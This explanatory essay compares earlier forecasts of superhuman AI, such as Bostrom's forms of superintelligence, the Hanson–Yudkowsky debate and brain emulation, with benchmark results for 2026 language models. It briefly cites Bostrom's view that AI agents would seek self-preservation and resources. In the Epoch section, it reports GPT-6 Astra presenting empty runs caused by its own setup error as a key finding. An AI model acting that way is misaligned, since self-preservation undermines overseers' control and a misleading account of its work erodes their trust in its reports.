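# What language models turned out to be like, compared with earlier forecasts of superhuman AI

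## What was forecast, and how such forecasts can be tested

Forecasts of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) are nearly as old as computers. Some concern timing. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that thinking machines would set off an explosive development in science around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994 (Muehlhauser 2016). Other forecasts concern the form advanced AI will take, such as whether one system or many will have superhuman ability, and what those systems will aim at. Most of the influential forecasts of form date from before language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its successors. Language models are now the most capable general AI in existence, so people can check the old descriptions against them.

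The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a language model. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections called weights. In pre-training, the network processes an immense quantity of material, much of it human writing from the internet, and predicts at each point what comes next. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make a better one more likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task. Developers then refine it, partly with chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded. People may supply the reward by rating answers. In mathematics and programming,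 a machine can often supply it by checking whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests, which is called a verifiable reward. Reasoning models produce intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer, and using more computation for these steps helps on hard problems. Earlier improvements came mostly from bigger models and more data, but during 2025 they came increasingly from reinforcement learning and other refinements after pre-training, and from computation at the time of use. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other tools to make agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

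### Superintelligence and the earlier pictures

The most advanced stage of AI progress is usually called superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its vocabulary, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he described three forms of it.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example was a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. The reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* reproduce his calculation that, at ten thousand times biological speed, the copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind across many very general domains.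 It does best at work that divides into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and, in the wording of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". The difference is like that between people and chimpanzees, which could not do algebra even if they had more time.

Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book, explains that, in his terms, the three have the same "indirect reach" but differ in "direct reach", the tasks they are good at themselves. Under his general definition, though, a system far above people at some tasks and below them at others is not a superintelligence of any form.

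The definition doesn't say how superhuman AI would come about, and forecasters disagreed about that. Good wrote in 1959 that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. From 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended a stronger version, in which a single program improves itself and leaves everyone else behind within weeks or less. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him at length, expected progress to spread across many projects. Hanson also thought that whole brain emulations, working software copies of particular human brains, might well arrive before hand-made AI. He later wrote a book about emulations, *The Age of Em* (2016).

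Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share certain dangerous behaviours. Bostrom built on this idea. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises his view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different goals would still share sub-goals such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that powerful AI could do without accumulated human knowledge. Eric Drexler, an engineer, proposed in 2019 that general intelligence would be a property of many task-focused services together, with no central agent. After the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, writers such as Gwern Branwen began to extrapolate from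 language models themselves.

Some of these pictures contradict one another and some merely concern different things. Seven questions make them comparable:

- Where does the ability come from? Forecasters variously named scanned brains, ingenious code, practice without human examples, and the stock of human knowledge.
- How broad is it? A system may play one game, or do most kinds of intellectual work.
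- How even is it? Two systems can cover the same tasks, one at a similar standard throughout and the other brilliantly here and badly there.
- How fast does it work, next to a person doing the same task?
- How many systems are there: one that dominates, several rivals, or a great many copies and services?
- How do they improve? The candidates include rewriting their own code, research by human engineers, larger computers, and learning on the job.
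- What do they aim at? The answer may be one fixed goal, whatever a user requests, or nothing that deserves the name of a goal.

Few forecasters took a position on all seven questions. Those who did could be right about the number of systems and wrong about their origin, so it makes sense to score each answer separately.

### The scoring rule

Many forecasts of when something will happen can be tested by checking whether it has happened by the predicted date. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reviewing the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, gives a workable rule for testing forecasts of what form AI would take. The reader imagines having believed each view when its author stated it, then asks which belief would have left them more surprised by what happened.

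Probability theory makes this exact. If view A gave an outcome E the probability P(E|A), and view B gave it P(E|B), the ratio P(E|A) / P(E|B) measures how strongly the outcome favours A over B. The surprise of E under view A is −log₂ P(E|A) bits, which is zero if A made E certain, one if A gave it the probability of a coin toss, and higher the less A expected it. (Pre-training improves a model's predictions of text by reducing the same quantity, up to the choice of units.) A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over ten outcomes will never be greatly surprised, but will score worse than anyone who put most of the probability on the right one.

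The rule only compares forecasts, so A can score better than B even when both did badly, and neither gets credit for an outcome that everybody expected. The rule also requires probabilities, which these forecasts seldom included. A scorer has to infer them from the prose, and two scorers can arrive at very different probabilities.

Estimates of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary greatly. A widely repeated claim counts 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, for an accuracy of 86%. In *futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu went through the list of predictions cited in support of that figure and put the accuracy at 7%. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had volunteers assess the predictions in one of Kurzweil's books. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's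 self-assessment was very inaccurate.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Loose wording accounts for part of the spread. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". People orbited the Earth in 1961 and walked on the Moon in 1969. The scorers behind Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, marked the forecast as incorrect, and a reader objected. The verdict depends on whether "space travel" means a few astronauts or something more like airline travel. Even when terms are carefully defined, the choice of definition can change the answer greatly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation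 of labour. Much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters comes from such differences in target, though Sarma and colleagues also find that people who share definitions and data still disagree substantially.

Some forecasts may be misquoted, and others are quoted without their context. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did write in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some loosely structured problem-solving and services that need a human face. Simon was also forecasting how machine ability would vary across kinds of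 work, but quoting the famous sentence alone leaves this out.

Testing a forecast requires extracting a testable claim from its original text. Armstrong and colleagues sort AI predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios ("if this, then that"), plans that should work if someone tries them, and general statements about the field or its problems. Forecasts of form are mostly scenarios and general statements, so the testable claim is often hard to find. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot recognise the truth of a certain sentence about itself. That conclusion does not limit what a machine could do in practice. His argument does yield a weaker claim that can be tested, which is that advanced AI should have trouble with self-reference. Extracting this claim also reveals his unstated assumption that a program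 on a real computer behaves like an ideal reasoner which instantly proves everything provable. Armstrong and colleagues warn against the temptation to exaggerate an opponent's claim until it fails, or to weaken an ally's until it is safe from refutation.

In hindsight, people also make the opposite error of finding a prediction where there was none. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted an accounting system that would treat wealth as energy. Admirers credit him with predicting Bitcoin because producing bitcoins consumes energy, but Luu notes that Bitcoin is far from the system Fuller described. The surprise rule helps a little here, because under it we consider what a believer would have expected beforehand, and nobody who believed Fuller would have expected a digital currency.

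The results also depend on whose forecasts are scored. Forecasters become famous partly by being right, so a sample of famous successes makes forecasting look more accurate than it is. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and found poor records throughout. Karnofsky asked the research firm Arb to examine Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, because they were not famous for correct predictions, and reached a kinder verdict. Choosing forecasters by reputation can also mislead. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research from outside the field, did far better than the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, although Armstrong and colleagues judged that the scientists should by every reasonable measure have been more reliable.

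The hardest problem in testing these forecasts is that many describe a final stage that has not arrived. Brundage complained in 2015 that newspaper writers were trying to refute Bostrom by listing the limits of current AI, when Bostrom was writing about systems that might be decades off. A defender can say the same about criticism based on language models. This defense has some merit, but the years before superintelligence can't support a view that implies nothing about them. Most of the forecasts do imply something testable about those years, if only about which approaches will work and who will be ahead. Sarma and colleagues find too few resolved forecasts even to calibrate the methods people use to predict dates, so scores for forecasts of the form AI would take will rest on a small number of cases.

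### An example: chess and poetry

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Programs might one day be that good, but they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. Offered a game, such a program might reply, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

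The testable claim is that beating every human at chess takes general intelligence. It concerns breadth, comes with a remark about aims, and gives no date. It can be clearly tested by checking what else the first program to beat the world champion could do. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in May 1997, and it could do nothing else. Davis remarked in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the version that played Kasparov a year earlier could not answer a question about whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

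Suppose that a believer in Hofstadter's view had given such a narrow champion a 5% chance, and that someone who thought chess only needed fast search had given it 80%. I invented these figures, but the first is a fair guess given Hofstadter's flat "No". The surprise is then 4.3 bits for the believer and 0.3 bits for the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 16 to 1 against Hofstadter's view. He had more or less conceded the point in February 1996, when he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not.

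Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers also believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. They were far more optimistic than Hofstadter about dates, but they shared his assumption that mastery of chess and general intelligence go together, so a champion that could only play chess should have surprised them too.

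After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, Davis tried to defend Hofstadter's forecast. He granted that events had disproved it as stated, and said it had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, unless hindsight was deceiving him. But he argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Kasparov lost a year later. Davis had allowed for that, writing that even then a reasoner who can abstract would have creative powers immeasurably beyond one who cannot. This may well be true, but no chess result could count against it, so chess results can't support it. General programs in 2026 will discuss poetry, but that doesn't support the forecast either, because Hofstadter's claim was about what it takes to beat everyone at chess.

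## What language models can and cannot do at the end of 2026

Unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess, a language model of late 2026 will attempt almost anything that a person can do at a computer. The results range from proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades to charts too flawed for an employer to accept. No single score captures this variation, so it helps to separate breadth, quality and reliability. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do competently. Quality is how good its best work is, and reliability is how often it works that well. Most tests measure one of these much better than the others.

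The strongest public models come from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra), Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) and Google (Gemini 4). Testers usually run a model in a harness, software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still access. The choice of harness can change a model's score a great deal.

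### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence of the quality of language models' work, because a proof is either right or wrong and experts have failed for decades to solve many open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder from December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined.

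Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Sceptics might expect AI to find mostly counterexamples, since computers are good at searching, but these figures don't support that.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how quickly AI's mathematical abilities have improved. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function, whose locations govern the distribution of the prime numbers. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude in August to make a real attempt at a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros that provably satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The full hypothesis was proved in November, also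 with AI.

OpenAI's AI had solved another famous problem in September by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down after a finite time. Mathematicians had sometimes made fluid equations break down by adding awkward, artificial forces, but the version of the problem with a million-dollar prize allows only smooth forces, as Quanta Magazine explains.

These results don't give a success rate. Around the end of July, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, OpenAI's Noam Brown mentioned failed attempts, including some on the Millennium Prize problems, among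 them Navier–Stokes and Riemann. The newsletter guessed in August that AI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried. Two of the Millennium problems were solved within the next three months, so the rate has probably risen, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

According to *About FrontierMath*, by the research group Epoch AI, the famous individual results establish that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics, but not how often it does. To measure this, Epoch keeps a fixed list of 50 open problems, sorted by significance with the help of an editorial board of mathematicians. In August, AI had solved 3 of them, mostly less interesting ones, but that count predates the autumn's results.

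The success rate is much clearer for problems with a known answer that a computer can check, such as FrontierMath's original problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Latent Space gives a more exact figure of 97.6%. A test with scores this high can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

### Physics, and the range of subjects

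*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ability in physics. The team asked specialists for the hardest research problems they could supply whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and impossible to guess, and collected 50, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty much longer. The team kept problems that AI could already solve, which the makers of some other tests discard, because they wanted a fair sample of the field's calculations.

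Most of the problems adapt a recent published calculation. One starts from a paper on black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and requires the corresponding result in four dimensions. The solver has to recognise the relevant paper from a terse description, rework its equations, and solve them numerically without the computation failing where they become singular. An author of the original paper took about a day to solve it.

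Each agent attempted each problem once, without human hints, and most problems had an eight-hour limit. Chandra and colleagues ran the whole set twice, once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $1.90 |
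| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $6.23 |

The costs are at the providers' list prices. With only 50 problems and a single run, small differences in the table mean little. If the problems were a random sample, 49 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. GLM did better without the web largely because, when it had the web, it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

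Astra's only real failure was on a problem that no model solved, in which the solver must find an equation that produces a given curve and has to interpret the question loosely. Astra at first appeared to have made several more mistakes, but when the contributors rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right in every case. The weaker models made cruder mistakes. Gemini and GLM, for example, used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional black-hole problem.

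TheoPhysEval is also unusually good evidence of how broad the models' knowledge is. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas that the questions don't supply, yet turning off web search made little difference to most scores, so the models must have memorised a large part of the research literature.

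Yet AI agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by the time of the test. Chandra and colleagues offer an explanation based on their experience, though they admit they can't quantify it. A calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a good question and reduced it to something solvable. When a problem is too hard, a good physicist finds a simpler, related one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at this. When asked for new problems, agents tended to focus on details a physicist would find dull.

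Tests that extend beyond science show that even models with similar overall scores differ in their strong and weak subjects. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from specialist firms in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance, biology and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a milder version of the same pattern. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put it at a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch's scale and at 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Some early users of GPT-6 Astra nevertheless considered it a fully capable engineer.

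Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives a less formal view of the same breadth. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a series of unrelated jobs. He told it to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console, and it read the code that controls the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. He also told it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sales representatives, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for it. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, so the business test is evidence only about planning.

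### ARC-AGI-3, a weakness that lasted months

At the start of 2026, unfamiliar games looked like a major exception to this breadth. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan a solution. The ARC Prize Foundation made it to measure the remaining gap between AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The score therefore depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on completing levels. Before the launch, the foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

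People can solve every puzzle game in the interactive reasoning benchmark, but when it launched, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.4% and its GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol had by then solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, so its failure at games that ordinary people could play showed how strikingly uneven its abilities were.

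OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the benchmark's official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The software also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI's engineers changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

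GPT-6 Astra arrived about five weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on a partly private set of games under the standard conditions, which let a model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 99.9%. With those features and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, but that forecast failed within the year.

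The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the near-perfect score to the software around Astra. This is partly right. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, against 30.16% for the same model in the official one. But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because the score under official conditions still rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves also doesn't seem to give it an unfair advantage over people, who remember why they made their last move. The lower score measures a harder and rather artificial task, in which the player must write down everything it will need later. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

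The foundation itself does not think either score makes Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. For the comparison with older forecasts, the episode mainly shows how quickly a list of AI's weaknesses can go out of date. Someone who tested the models in the spring would have found them almost helpless at learning a new game, but by September the best one was learning new games more efficiently than the typical person.

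### Work without an answer key

The tasks discussed so far have answers that someone can check. Epoch AI looked for the limits of current models in its own work, much of which has no such answer. In the first full round in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, AI data centre research and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

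Epoch judged the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. Each score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported an average of 65% for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have satisfied the easier items and Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

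In November Epoch tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, the analysis of a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% in the hand grading, compared with 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

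The failures have much in common with what the physicists noticed. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts, had trouble picking out the important findings, and rated their own output above better human work. In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information.

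Two features of the test make the models look somewhat worse than they are. First, they had one attempt and no feedback, conditions few employees work under. Second, Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Models will keep failing at tasks chosen this way, however good they become. Still, the remaining tasks are ordinary work in a small research organisation, and a system that can solve problems beyond most professional mathematicians can't yet do them as well as the staff.

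Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2 suggest that noticing a problem is often harder for the model than fixing it. He asked it to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that people would enjoy. Fable covered all 35 major works on the reading list and annotated them from Auden's published criticism, and neither Mollick nor the other AI systems he used for checking found a major error. But the first version was joyless, with fifteen weeks of web pages and tests. After he complained, the next version opened with a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own vague instructions.

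Epoch has seen a similar gap in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best AI attempt to invent a new training method achieved 15% of the gain from a human-made one.

### Pictures and physical situations

People can tell at a glance whether a full bookcase has room for another book. In *Import AI 476*, Clark (2026) describes Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of this kind of judgement with 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The answers depend on what a scene implies but doesn't show directly. One question is whether the chains in a picture of horses pulling a plough carry the weight of the plough's drag. Others are about what happened just before a scene, what is within somebody's reach, or what a person standing elsewhere could see.

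People correctly answered 93.1% of a set of questions about images and videos on the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored 53.6%, and two Chinese models with freely downloadable weights scored about half that. The most common errors were missing the detail that decides the answer and misidentifying an object or person. Performance was similar on images and videos, so the difficulty isn't limited to following events over time.

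This is the largest gap between ordinary people and the best models in any of these tests, and hardly anyone regards the task as intellectual work. A model can do research calculations in quantum gravity and still misjudge a bookshelf. Clark also notes that a language model now answers more than half of these questions, although many people had assumed they would require a quite different sort of AI. After ARC-AGI-3, it would be rash to expect the gap to last.

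Models do better at operating a computer through its screen, which also requires vision. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill.

### Long tasks and reliability

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the models' success rates to how long the tasks take people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

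Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. In METR's 2025 data, a model that had to succeed 80% of the time could handle only tasks about five times shorter. The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A fivefold difference between the 50% and 80% points gives b ≈ 0.86. Suppose that this slope still holds and that a model has a horizon of eight hours. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, 95% of the time on tasks of a quarter of an hour, and 99% of the time on tasks of about two minutes. Newer models may well be steadier than the slope from 2025 implies. The arithmetic does explain how a system that sometimes completes a day's work can still need checking on short jobs.

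Agents can work on a task for hours. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests physics research from start to finish, found that GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort worked for 1.7 hours on average, and one run in twenty lasted more than five hours. It is harder to measure how coherent the work stays over that time, and games are one way to do it. Epoch tests models on Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which a player builds a deck of cards and early choices affect the whole run. In six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, where GPT-6 Astra won 98%. On the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

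The game is nearly ten years old, so the models had probably learned a lot about it from their training data. To check this, Epoch also used the 2026 sequel. Astra won 35% of runs on the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. Mantell and Stewart conclude that prior knowledge can't account for all of the models' success. The results also limit what one can infer from ARC-AGI-3, because the same model learns small new games faster than the typical person but is still far behind the best people at a long one.

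Paid freelance work involves long tasks and requires the kind of judgement that Epoch tested. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of real digital projects from freelance platforms, and an agent succeeds only if it completes the whole project to a professional standard. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in late 2025, and HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* put the figure at under 5% in mid-2026. Those agents predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the current figure is probably higher.

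A system with a very good average record can still fail in peculiar ways, as Waymo's driverless cars show. Waymo uses dedicated driving software, and its record is much longer than that of any language-model agent. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred its cars from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), there were no injuries or collisions, but Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. A human driver with so few crashes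 would be very unlikely to drive around a police blockade, so people who judge the cars by their crash record alone will not expect such a failure.

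## The forecast of human minds copied into fast computers

Forecasters once saw whole brain emulation, the copying of particular human brains into software, as a serious rival to hand-made AI. If a human driver would stop at a police roadblock, a software copy of that driver presumably would too. The approach is attractive because engineers could obtain human abilities without working out how those abilities arise. They would only need to know the brain's parts, how the parts connect, and the local rules by which each part responds to the others.

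Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) set out a plan for developing the technology, following a workshop in Oxford the year before. They thought emulation had a well-defined goal that looked reachable by extending existing techniques, whereas AI research had no clear way to measure how far it was from success. But they listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

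### How an emulation would work

Suppose that a brain has a state x(t) at time t, receives input I, and produces output O. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

where f is the rule by which the state changes and g determines the output. Another system simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of states, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

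To make an emulation, technicians first scan a dead brain by chemically preserving it, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging the slices with a microscope. The workshop's participants thought the scan would need a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres across or less.

Software then turns the images into a model. It corrects distortions, traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), identifies each cell's type, and estimates how each connection behaves. Finally, a computer simulates the brain by repeatedly updating all these parts, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

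The plan assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program that imitates an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents underneath, because the currents matter only through their effect on the bits. Emulation works only if the brain has a similar level, below which the details make no difference. Most participants placed this level somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises an objection from the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that a model would have to include individual molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

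### Why Hanson expected emulations first

Hanson used emulation as his reference point for machine intelligence in general. In a mailing-list message, *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, Hanson (2007) wrote that he started from a rough estimate of how long emulation would take and wanted to compare AI with that. Someone replied by asking whether anyone had ever first reproduced a useful effect by copying biology at a lower level, without understanding the principles behind it.

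A year later, Hanson's *Setting the Stage*, part of his debate with Yudkowsky, explained why he guessed that emulation would come before hand-made AI. Reasonable projections of trends suggested that emulation would take two to six decades, and he accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that success with hand-made AI was many decades away. Yudkowsky expected hand-made AI first, but Hanson called the disagreement modest.

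Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, also from 2008, forecast what would happen next. The first emulation would cost too much to sell. Its makers would look for shortcuts in the simulation, checking each time that the copy stayed sane, and quickly cut its cost by several orders of magnitude. They would begin sales when an emulation, after allowing for its speed, cost well below the wages of some profession. Owners could then make as many copies as they needed and run the fastest ones on urgent projects, such as designing better computer chips.

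Hanson expected competition to keep any one project from taking over. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the post, was less sure. He argued that a project could copy a few experts who shared an ideology and so acquire millions of skilled workers with exactly the same initial aims.

*The Age of Em* describes the society that Hanson thought would result. Most emulations descend from a few hundred unusually productive people, because an employer can copy the best worker in a field instead of hiring the second best. A typical emulation thinks about a thousand times faster than a person, and can run faster with more hardware. Copying pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware. A busy worker can make a copy that does one job for a few hours and then retires or ends. The economy doubles every month or so, and the era may last only one or two calendar years.

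Many readers doubted the premise. One commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, predicted in 2008 that emulations would have negligible economic value because engineered minds would take the jobs. The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that the book's reasoning was not rigorous even if the technology was possible. He was not a hostile reader. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as saying that Hanson's research first strikes him as impossible and then stays on his mind for years. Nobody can test the social details without emulations, but Hanson derived them from a few basic properties (human skills, cheap copying and adjustable speed), and we can check whether language models have these properties.

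### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

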